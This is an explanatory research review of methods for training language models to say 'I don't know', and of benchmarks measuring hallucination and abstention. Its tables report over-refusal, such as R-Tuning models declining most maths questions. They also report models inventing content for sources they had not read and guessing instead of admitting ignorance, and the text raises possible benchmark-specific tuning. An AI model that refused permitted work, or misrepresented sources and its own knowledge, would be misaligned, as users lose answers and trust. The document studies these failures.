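Training a model directly to say "I don't know" makes it decline far more of the questions it would get wrong. But the model also loses correct answers, sometimes most of them, and the skill carries over unevenly to new kinds of question. Developers can fine-tune the model on examples where the target answer is a refusal, or use reinforcement learning to reward it for abstaining. Comparing these direct methods with ordinary training on the same questions shows what the indirect measures leave out.

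### Labelling questions by what the model knows

Refusal-aware tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on data that developers have adjusted to one model's knowledge. It goes back to two papers from late 2023, *R-Tuning* by Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) and *Alignment for Honesty* by Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023). The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model every question in a training set, once or several times.
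2. Compare its answers with the correct ones, and label each question known or unknown.
3. Keep a correct answer as the target for known questions, and replace the target for unknown ones with "I don't know".
4. Fine-tune the model on the result.

In one example, Yang and colleagues ask a model to name the dwarf who is a main character in "The Lord of the Rings". In ten attempts, the model correctly answers Gimli three times and gives wrong answers, such as Thorin Oakenshield, seven times. If the developer counts a question as known when at least 30% of the attempts are right, the training target is Gimli. With a stricter threshold, the target is an apology for being unable to answer. Another version of the method keeps all ten attempts, so the model trains on three copies of the question with Gimli as the target and seven with the apology.

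In the original R-Tuning, Zhang, Diao and colleagues kept the correct answer as the target for every question and added "I am sure" if the model had got the question right or "I am unsure" if it had not. They replaced the answer only in a variant, but later work such as *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses the name R-Tuning for the version with "I don't know" as the target.

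### Direct and indirect training on the same questions

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets with no documents to consult. Two copies had only indirect training. One was trained on correct answers by SFT, and the other by reinforcement learning that scored a correct answer 1 and anything else −1. For R-Tuning, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the target to "I don't know" if none was right. The TruthRL method is also reinforcement learning, but it uses three rewards: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

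| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 78% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning for correctness | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 100% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 42% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 30% |

(The last two columns follow from the published figures. Wei and colleagues use "hallucination rate" for the share of wrong answers.)

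Both kinds of indirect training eliminated refusals. Reinforcement learning for correctness raised right answers by almost 5 points but wrong ones by 10, because the model now answered everything. TruthRL cut wrong answers by more than half. Its accuracy was about 1 point lower than the original model's and almost 6 points lower than that of the copy trained only for correctness. R-Tuning made the model decline about as often as TruthRL did, but with fewer right answers and more wrong ones, so it was worse at choosing which questions to decline.

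The effect on right answers differs between models. In Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthRL reduced wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9%, but right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

### Setting the reward for abstaining

The size of the reward for abstaining determines how sure a model must be for answering to be worthwhile. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount for "I don't know". If that amount is 0.3, the model should answer only when it is more than 65% sure, because an answer with a 65% chance of being right also earns 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3 on average.

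The researchers trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option.

| Reward for abstaining | Answer only above | Qwen3 4B: right | Wrong | Declined | Granite 3.3 2B: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% |
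| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

(Some rows do not add up to exactly 100%.)

At −0.5, abstaining earns no more than a blind guess among four options, and neither model ever declined. At 0.3, Qwen gave far fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Before training, with "I don't know" already among the options, it got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong. Training removed about 17 of each per 100 questions. Its refusals were still better than random, since the share of its answers that were right rose from 71% to 82%. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

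When declining a question scored 0.3, Granite declined every one. This makes sense for a model that cannot distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Before training, it was right slightly less than half the time, so answering every question would have scored just below zero on average, less than the 0.3 for declining.

The effect of the reward also varies by question, because the training method compares each attempt with the others on the same question. Suppose that, under TruthRL's rewards, a model attempts a question eight times and is right six times, wrong once and declines once. The average reward is 5/8, so the refusal scores below average and becomes less likely. *UCPO* (2026) treats this as a flaw that penalises honest doubt, and calculates the reward for uncertainty separately. Wei and colleagues regard it as the intended effect. Their view fits the reward better,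 since a model that is right three times out of four should answer when the penalty for an error equals the reward for a correct answer.

### Never declining and always declining

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model already gives. On hard maths problems with open-ended answers, Granite chose "I don't know" 0.03% of the time before training. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it never declined. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, explain why a heavier penalty may not help. If the model answers on every attempt, the penalty lowers all the rewards equally, so it cancels out when training compares the attempts.

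Jha and colleagues partly solved this by fine-tuning Granite on some refusals before reinforcement learning. When they replaced a random 30% of the target answers with "I don't know", the model declined 39% of the maths problems but got only 35% right, compared with 66% after reinforcement learning alone. Choosing the refusals by R-Tuning's method worked worse, with 21% right and 34% wrong. The researchers think this was because refusals dominated the model's output, making up about 60% of it before reinforcement learning began.

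A model can also get stuck declining everything. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on maths with 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Under a standard training method, it ended up abstaining on every training problem. Once nearly all the attempts at a problem are refusals, their rewards barely differ, so the model has little to learn from and the updates shrink towards zero. Developers usually add a penalty that pulls the model back towards its original version, but Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* that this pull fades along with the reward signal.

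Arora and colleagues changed what training maximises. Their method, GracefulRL, replaces the average reward with

(1 − *c*) log *p*(right) + *c* log(1 − *p*(wrong))

where *c* is the value of abstaining, from 0 to 1. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a model that almost never gives a right answer is under strong pressure to give more of them. The second term rewards it for avoiding errors, whether by answering correctly or by declining.

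A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters was trained with reinforcement learning to follow instructions about how cautious to be. On AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, wrong answers fell from 79.1% when the model was told always to attempt an answer to 8.9% when it was told to be careful. Correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. This was the best result among these experiments at replacing errors with refusals, and it shows that reinforcement learning can teach abstention on open-ended maths.

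### Unanswerable questions and the questions a model cannot answer

A model can learn to recognise flawed questions without learning the limits of its knowledge. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. They fine-tuned it on examples built from AbstentionBench, then used reinforcement learning on maths problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. One problem asked for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. A refusal earned 0.3 points, or 1 point if it correctly identified what was missing.

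| Model | Right (answerable) | Declined (answerable) | Declined (unanswerable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Original, with five worked examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

Abstain-R1 looks better than the original model on nearly every measure. It correctly explained what was missing in 55% of the unanswerable questions, up from less than 1%. The third row is a fairer comparison, because that model had the same training except for the unanswerable questions. It was about 10 points more accurate than Abstain-R1 on answerable questions but almost never declined unanswerable ones. Worked examples in the prompt also produced much of the gain in refusals, without any training.

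The rewards for answerable questions limit what Abstain-R1 could learn. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned 0 and a refusal lost 1. The researchers added this penalty to prevent over-refusal, and it cut the share of answerable questions the model declined from 36% to 20%. But a model that doesn't know the answer to an answerable question scores better by guessing. Adam Kalai's birthday is such a question, so the same rewards would favour inventing a date over admitting ignorance.

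Training on unanswerable questions also risks teaching the model to recognise them by surface features. For instance, it could learn to search a maths problem for undefined symbols, which would not help it notice that a question about a dog's medicine leaves out the dog's weight. Liang and colleagues describe refusals learned by SFT as often formulaic and sensitive to paraphrasing. The evidence for such shortcuts is mostly indirect, and Arora and colleagues' model sometimes behaved in ways surface cues would not explain. In one case it worked through a problem, found a discrepancy in its result and only then wrote that it was not confident and did not know.

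### Over-refusal

Over-refusal is the most common side effect of refusal-aware tuning. Yang and colleagues measure it as the share of the model's correct answers that become refusals after training.

A model trained to say "I don't know" can decline far too often on questions unlike those it was trained on. Wei and colleagues tested their models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The original Llama model solved 83.0% of them. After R-Tuning, which trains a model to say "I don't know", on CRAG's factual questions, it solved 2.4% and declined 91.3%. The TruthRL model solved 84.6% and declined 2.7%.

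An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, found the same problem with factual questions. They trained Llama 3 8B on ParaRel, a set of questions about how things are related, and tested it on three other sets. The table compares R-Tuning with their method, FISCORE.

| Correct answers on | Original | R-Tuning | FISCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (used in training) | 48.8% | 40.5% | 59.4% |
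| TriviaQA (trivia) | 68.4% | 26.3% | 61.7% |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 37.1% | 10.8% | 21.7% |
| SciQ (science exams) | 65.3% | 14.6% | 52.4% |

R-Tuning lost 8 points on questions like those it had trained on and between 26 and 51 points on the others, mostly by declining.

FISCORE gives each attempt its own reward. The model answers a question ten times and says after each answer whether it is sure. A program groups answers with the same meaning. The model earns a point for "sure" if its answer belongs to a group of at least five, and for "unsure" if the group is smaller. It also earns a reward for being correct. FISCORE kept far more correct answers on the unfamiliar sets, although it still lost 15 points on Natural Questions. On ParaRel itself, R-Tuning had the better combined score for answering known questions and declining unknown ones. FISCORE's confidence reward doesn't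 check whether an answer is correct, so a model that makes the same mistake five times in ten still earns a point for being sure of it.

Refusal-aware tuning makes models decline too much partly because its labels become outdated as fine-tuning changes what the model can answer. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on the MMLU questions it already answered most correctly and confidently. The model's accuracy improved on 69% of the questions it had been getting right less than half the time. In refusal-aware tuning, many of these would have been labelled "unknown", so the model would have kept being trained to refuse questions it was becoming able to answer.

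Wei and colleagues saw a milder version in reinforcement learning. When they added a bonus for declining questions that the original model could not answer, TruthRL's score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to labels that stayed fixed while the model's knowledge changed. TruthRL's ordinary rewards avoid the problem because they depend on what the model answers at each point in training.

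Labels can also conflict, because a threshold turns small differences in knowledge into opposite targets. Suppose a question counts as known if the model answers it correctly in at least five of ten attempts. If the model has an even chance of being right on each attempt, the question will be labeled as known 62% of the time. Two such questions will get opposite labels 47% of the time, even if they concern the same topic. The model is then trained to answer one confidently and refuse the other, although it knows both equally well.

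Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, avoided this conflict on questions with known answers. They trained a reward model on ranked pairs of responses to these questions. If every attempt at a question was right, they ranked an answer above a refusal, and if every attempt was wrong, they ranked a refusal above an answer. If the results were mixed, they ranked a right answer above a wrong one and left refusals out. For questions without known answers, they still used a threshold, ranking an answer above a refusal if more than half of the attempts agreed and below it if fewer than half did.

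Learned abstention can also weaken during training. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the responses to "helpful" fine-tuning examples as refusals, abstention often rose sharply at first, then gradually fell as fine-tuning continued.

### Where learned abstention transfers

Zhang, Diao and colleagues called refusal a "meta-skill" that a model can apply to tasks it has not trained on, but their own results were mixed. They tested models on subjects left out of training and scored how well each model's confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons and lost in two.

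Later experiments include some clear successes. TruthRL trained Llama only on CRAG, yet its wrong answers on Natural Questions fell from 49.2% to 30.9%, while right answers stayed at about 44%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, wrong answers fell from 53.9% to 18.9% and right answers fell by less than 1 point. Abstain-R1 increased the share of unanswerable questions its model declined on two benchmarks not used in training, from 30% to 40% on one and from 82% to 91% on the other.

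Arora and colleagues tested the broadest transfer, from training on maths to AbstentionBench's questions about history, medicine, geography and other subjects. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model declines most of the questions it should and few of the others. Their model scored 0.677 with the most cautious instruction, compared with 0.590 for a standard chat model of the same size. With a bolder instruction, their model scored only 0.472, so the result depended heavily on the prompt's wording.

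Other attempts transferred poorly. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on arithmetic and on word problems from GSM8K. They built preferences from the known solutions for arithmetic, but used only the agreement between the model's own answers for GSM8K.

| | Arithmetic, before | Arithmetic, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 36.1% | 31.9% | 24.6% | 17.0% |
| Wrong | 59.4% | 11.9% | 73.8% | 40.4% |
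| Share of answers that were right | 38% | 73% | 25% | 30% |

In arithmetic, the model learned to decline mainly the questions it would have got wrong. On GSM8K, it also gave many fewer wrong answers, but the answers it still gave were only slightly more likely to be right, so it was not much better than chance at choosing which questions to decline.

*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models to abstain on questions about when things happened, and found that this ability was hard to transfer to other subjects. Supervised fine-tuning helped somewhat, while reinforcement learning made the models overconfident.

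A model trained to decline questions it is unsure about can do this less well on a different set of questions, even when both sets are short and factual. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B on TriviaQA with four versions of an abstention reward, then told it to answer only if it was more than 65% or 85% sure. The best version answered 28% of new TriviaQA questions and got 22% of those answers wrong. On Natural Questions, it was more cautious and answered only 10%, but it got 49% of those answers wrong. Under the stated penalties for wrong answers, all four versions scored lower on Natural Questions than a model that declined everything. They still scored much higher than the model without this training, which answered 57% of the questions and got 74% of those answers wrong. Each run used just 504 training questions, and the differences between the four versions varied when the researchers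 repeated the training, so a larger experiment might turn out better.

Good results from direct training on one set of questions do not guarantee good results on another, and how well the training transfers depends on the method. On unfamiliar questions, TruthRL and FISCORE kept far more correct answers than R-Tuning did, but in *When Silence Is Golden*, fine-tuning transferred better than reinforcement learning.

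### Better refusals or better answers?

Some of the success of abstention training comes from improved answers rather than improved refusals. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, separated the two using a simple count:

errors left = errors before − net answers corrected − wrong answers withheld

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it declines 30 questions, including 24 it used to get wrong, and makes 4 fewer errors on the other 70. It now gets 12 of those 70 wrong. If it had declined the same 30 questions but left its other answers unchanged, it would get 16 wrong.

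To compare methods fairly, the researchers made each one answer the same share of questions. They took a model with no abstention training, scored its confidence in each answer with a separate classifier, and withheld enough of the least confident answers to match the abstention-trained model's answer rate. They then did the same with a model trained only to be correct. The figures are the share of given answers that were wrong, averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions.

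| Abstention training | Its errors | Original model, same answer rate | Model trained for correctness, same answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than withholding the original model's least confident answers. TruthRL did better because it answered more questions correctly, a gain that training for correctness also produced. It was no better at choosing which questions to decline. About 84% of the questions it declined were ones the original model had got wrong, and a good confidence score picked out wrong answers at the same rate.

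This does not show that indirect measures are enough on their own. A model trained only for correctness would still have answered every question if the researchers had not added a separate step to withhold some answers. TruthRL was ahead by a fraction of a point on the two ordinary chat models but behind by 5 points on the reasoning model. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and results may differ for larger ones.

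Abstention training also gives developers little control over how often the model declines. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining, the share of questions it answered varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings, and a lower reward did not always make it answer more. Wei and colleagues tried the same three rewards on CRAG, giving the model documents to consult, and its refusal rate rose from 15% to 34%. In Jha and colleagues' experiment, raising the reward from −0.25 to 0 increased the share of questions Granite declined from 7% to 78%.

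## How often do current models answer when they should decline?

Current models differ widely in how often they answer when they should decline. Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on a demanding test of factual knowledge, but when it doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer instead of declining more than half the time. For two versions of Google's Gemini 4, the figure is about 4%.

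### How AA-Omniscience works

Both figures come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Jackson and colleagues built the first version from 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask about a Privy Council case from 2020. The researchers also tested the questions on models from many companies to make sure they were hard.

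Each question has one short, exact answer, so the benchmark covers the case that AbstentionBench leaves out, where an answer exists but the model may never have learned it.

The models work without a search engine or documents. The prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident, and adds that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. A second model grades each reply. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a source, the question counts as not attempted.

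The main result is the net score:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

A correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 point, and a refusal or partly correct answer scores 0. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% confident. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked fourth out of 36 models in the first round of tests.

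### The most accurate model

Artificial Analysis ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first in the current version of the benchmark, v1.1. The model answered 79% of the questions correctly and 12% incorrectly, and it declined or only partly answered the other 9%. Its net score is 67, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't get right, which is 12/21, or about 57%.

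Artificial Analysis rounds both scores, so the true rate could be between 51% and 63%. The same calculation gives 59% and 57% for Fable 5.2 at its next two lower effort settings. For an older model, Claude 4.1 Opus, it gives 49%, close to the published rate of 48%.

Fable 5.2 was right on about 79 of every 91 questions it answered, or 87%, so its rate of 57% does not mean that it guesses recklessly. If each answer had an 87% chance of being right, giving all 91 would be the best policy under the net score. To do better, the model would have to identify which 12 were wrong.

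The policy looks much worse if errors are heavily penalized. At 9 points per error, Fable 5.2's answers would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 per 100 questions, so a user would be better off with no answers. The model might decline more often if the prompt stated that penalty, but the benchmark does not test this.

The score may also reflect answers from more than one model. Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5.2 with "default fallback", which means another model can handle some requests. When the earlier Fable 5 came out in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the model had sent 9% of the benchmark's questions to Claude Opus 4.8.

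### Gemini 4 and a very small model

Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest hallucination rates in v1.1, both about 4%. When they don't give a fully correct answer, they almost always decline or give a partly correct one.

The rankings put a limit on how accurate they can be. Neither is among the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64. If *a* is a model's accuracy and its hallucination rate is 4%, its net score is

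100 × (*a* − 0.04 × (1 − *a*))

For this to be no higher than 64, *a* can be at most about 66%, even allowing for rounding.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79% | at most 66% |
| Wrong | 12% | about 1–4% |
| Declined or partly right | 9% | at least 33% |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4% |
| Net score | 67 | at most 64 |

(All figures except Fable 5.2's accuracy and net score, and Gemini's hallucination rate, follow from the published scores and rankings.)

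The Gemini models therefore give at most about a third as many wrong answers as Fable 5.2, but they also give fewer right ones. Which is more useful depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. A Gemini model that got 60% of the questions right and 1.6% wrong would score higher than Fable 5.2 if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about 1.8 points.

LFM3-1.7B, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. A model of that size can hold few of the facts in the benchmark, so it can reach such a rate only by declining almost everything. For instance, if it answered 5% of the questions correctly, a rate of 8% would mean it got 7.6% wrong and declined or partly answered the other 87%. Its net score would then be −2.6, slightly below the zero that a model would score by never answering.

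The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. If Fable 5.2 correctly answered one more question in every hundred instead of declining it, its wrong answers would stay at 12 but its failures would fall from 21 to 20, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%.

The net score and the hallucination rate don't show how many of Gemini's refusals were appropriate, but Pan and colleagues' two-pass test could, because it makes a model answer the questions it declined.

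### Ten months on the same questions

Scores from v1.1 are not directly comparable with the first results, from November 2025. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000 and uses a different grading model. The company dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, corrected others and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new set, although the models themselves have not changed.

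But Artificial Analysis kept using the original questions until the autumn of 2026, so models from before then can be compared on them.

| Model | Date | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 |
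| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 53% | 40% | 85% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |

(The shares of wrong answers and some of the other figures follow from published scores, so they are approximate.)

The 2025 Claude and GPT-5 figures come from Jackson and colleagues' paper and launch announcement. The Gemini 3 Pro figures come from a news report, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, which gives the model's net score and its lead in accuracy over Grok 4. The figures for both Fable models come from Artificial Analysis's (2026) review of Fable 5.1.

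Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Fable 5.1, Anthropic's best model nearly doubled its share of right answers and reduced its share of wrong ones by about a quarter. Yet its hallucination rate, which is how often it gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, rose from 48% to 73%.

The error rate alone is a poor measure of how often a model declines when it should. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Fable 5 both got 22% of the questions wrong. Haiku, a small model, answered few questions correctly but usually declined the rest. Fable 5 answered four times as many correctly, but usually guessed at the rest instead of declining.

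Newer versions within the same series also guessed more. Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions than Fable 5, so its net score did not change. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Users who value each right answer as much as they dislike each wrong one would still prefer Opus 5.

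General ability was a poor predictor of these scores even in the first results. Llama 3.1 405B, an older open model, had a higher net score than Kimi K2 Thinking, a newer one that did better on most other tests. Jackson and colleagues attribute Llama's result to its relatively low hallucination rate of 51%.

### Longer conversations with cited sources

Short factual questions make abstaining easy, because the whole reply can be "I don't know". In a long answer, a model has to decide separately about each claim, and may need to leave out a detail or admit that it has no source for it. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After each of the first two replies, another model wrote a follow-up question, so each conversation had three turns.

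Every prompt included an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. An automated judge looked up the sources, reading the full text where possible. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the source did not exist, if the model had described the source wrongly, or if the source did not support the claim. In one example, a model cited the real paper on SimpleQA but said that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, when its questions must have answers that don't change over time.

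Without web search, 60% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims failed this test, compared with 30% with web search. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the rates were 54% and 38%. These averages include programming, where Fan and colleagues counted responses containing invented packages or functions rather than individual claims. The rates have a different denominator from those on AA-Omniscience because they exclude refusals. They also include claims that may be true but that the cited source does not support.

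Fan and colleagues separated the two kinds of failure for the questions about research papers. One claim can fail in both ways.

| Model | Source missing or wrongly described | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28% | 74% |
| … with web search | 6% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 84% |
| … with web search | 7% | 30% |

Search helped the models find real papers, but they still attributed claims to papers that did not contain them. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open directly from the search results. The models often made up the missing content instead of admitting that they had not read the relevant passage.

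Between 3% and 20% of the false references from the first reply appeared again later in the conversation. Hallucination rates tended to rise from turn to turn in the legal, medical and research conversations. They fell in the programming conversations, probably because the follow-up questions became narrower.

The automated judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, slightly less often than the annotators agreed with each other (92.5%). The study's age is a more serious limitation. Fan and colleagues published it in February 2026, and its models date from 2025, so the figures may overstate how often the best current models fail.

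Hallucination rates depend at least as much on the questions as on the model. Fan and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, which reports a hallucination rate of only about 1% on LongFact. That benchmark asks for long answers about well-documented topics. On HalluHard, which asks about obscure details, models from the same family had rates of 65% to 85% without web search.

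### Obscure facts and invented ones

HalluHard's main test does not measure how often a model declines, so Fan and colleagues ran a second test with 350 short questions. Some were about artworks and research papers that do not exist. Others, worded the same way, were about real but obscure ones, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations.

The models abstained much more often on the invented items than on the obscure ones, for which they more often made up answers. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data contain nothing about an invented title but just enough about an obscure one to make a guess worthwhile. This fits what Lindsey and colleagues found inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name could suppress the tendency to decline. A test that used only invented names would therefore overstate how well a model recognises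 gaps in its knowledge.

The experiment also gave mixed results on AbstentionBench's finding that reasoning training reduces abstention. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning than without it, especially on obscure facts, while DeepSeek's models abstained less.

### Questions about public life

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tests chatbots on questions that ordinary people might ask. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its 2026 benchmark, its staff asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers scored the replies on whether they were accurate, current, consistent, balanced and open about sources and uncertainty.

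Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation surrounding the more sensitive topics. When the chatbots made mistakes, they often left out a detail or presented outdated rules or figures as current. Several described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. A better reply would have asked where the user lived or explained that the rules differ.

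Such errors need not come from gaps in a model's knowledge. A chatbot may have learned the rules for both Scotland and England and still answer as if it didn't matter which one the user means. AA-Omniscience cannot detect this failure because it excludes ambiguous questions. Full Fact's set of questions is too small to establish how common the failure is, but it shows that the problem affects real products on topics where mistakes can lead people to lose their entitlements.

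In a separate analysis, Full Fact describes cases in which Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, misidentified video footage. Grok said that footage of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv, and that a police video of a crowd at a London rally showed an anti-lockdown protest from 2020. In both cases, it would have been better for Grok to say that it could not identify the footage.

The Open Data Institute, which built another British benchmark on questions about public services, also found high levels of inconsistency and called for systems to be open about uncertainty. Users may not catch these failures by checking. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* quotes the second International AI Safety Report, from February 2026, which warns that people tend to follow incorrect automated advice, partly because they overlook signs of error.

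### What could explain the differences?

Scores for finished models cannot isolate the effect of cleaner data, a different reward or training on refusals, because developers usually change several of these at once and rarely disclose which one produced a result. The Claude results fit the view that added knowledge does not make a model better at abstaining. But Anthropic may also have changed how it rewards refusals, perhaps because it judged that users prefer an attempted answer.

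Gemini's results are harder to explain by added knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro gave wrong answers to about 85% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 4% for the two Gemini 4 models. The questions changed in between, but that probably doesn't explain most of the drop, since Fable 5.2 still had a rate of about 57% on the new questions. Greater accuracy alone would not explain it either, so something other than knowledge probably changed how Gemini decides whether to answer.

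This is serious evidence that developers can greatly reduce wrong answers in a leading model. The change may have come from training the model directly to abstain, from a different reward, or from the model more closely following the benchmark's instruction to answer only when confident. If it came mostly from following the instruction, Gemini 4 could guess more when users don't mention confidence. In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA experiment, GPT-5-mini almost never declined under instructions that errors carried no penalty.

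Some models may also have learned the benchmark's published questions. To check for this, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on public and private questions. The scores were almost perfectly correlated, and on average the models did 0.2 points worse on the public questions. Widespread memorisation is therefore unlikely, but this comparison would not show whether a developer had trained a model to decline questions in this style.

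Developers now have more reason to make models decline when they should. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, did not include AA-Omniscience. The current index gives it a weight of 15%, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. Unlike most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues surveyed, the index therefore gives credit for declining, although a model that refused every question would get the full 5%.

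Outside researchers could test these explanations if Google released copies of Gemini 4 from before and after each training stage, as the Allen Institute for AI did with Tülu 3.

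## What would it take to guarantee appropriate refusal?

A developer can guarantee that a system answers at most a chosen share of questions wrongly, on average, provided that future questions resemble a set of test questions with known answers. No known method guarantees the right decision on every question. The available guarantees limit wrong answers, so a system can meet them by declining far too often.

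### What "guarantee" could mean

The word could refer to any of three standards:

- The system is never wrong. A program that always replies "I don't know" meets this standard.
- The system is wrong at most a stated share of the time, such as 5% of questions on average. A program that always declines meets this one too.
- The system makes the right decision on each question, answering if its answer would be right and declining otherwise. This is appropriate refusal, and a program that always declines falls short of it.

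A low error rate on a test implies none of these on new kinds of questions. Suppose an assistant correctly answers 990 questions about country capitals and gets 10 questions about obscure people's birthdays wrong, for an error rate of 1%. If half of its users' questions are about birthdays, the same assistant will have an error rate of 50%.

### Selective prediction

In 1970, C. K. Chow described the best trade-off between errors and refusals for a recognition system whose chance of error on each input is known. As Kotte (2026) explains in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, the system should answer when that chance is below a threshold and decline otherwise. No other rule makes fewer errors on average while answering the same number of questions, because any change would replace a safer answer with a riskier one. When a test subtracts points for errors, the size of the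 penalty determines the threshold.

Nobody knows a language model's true chance of error on a given question. Selective prediction therefore uses a confidence score, *g*(*x*), and answers only if the score is at least λ. The score could be the number of repeated answers that agree, or the output of a classifier that reads the model's activations. Two measures describe the result:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

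risk = wrong answers / questions answered

Raising λ lowers coverage, but it lowers risk only if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones.

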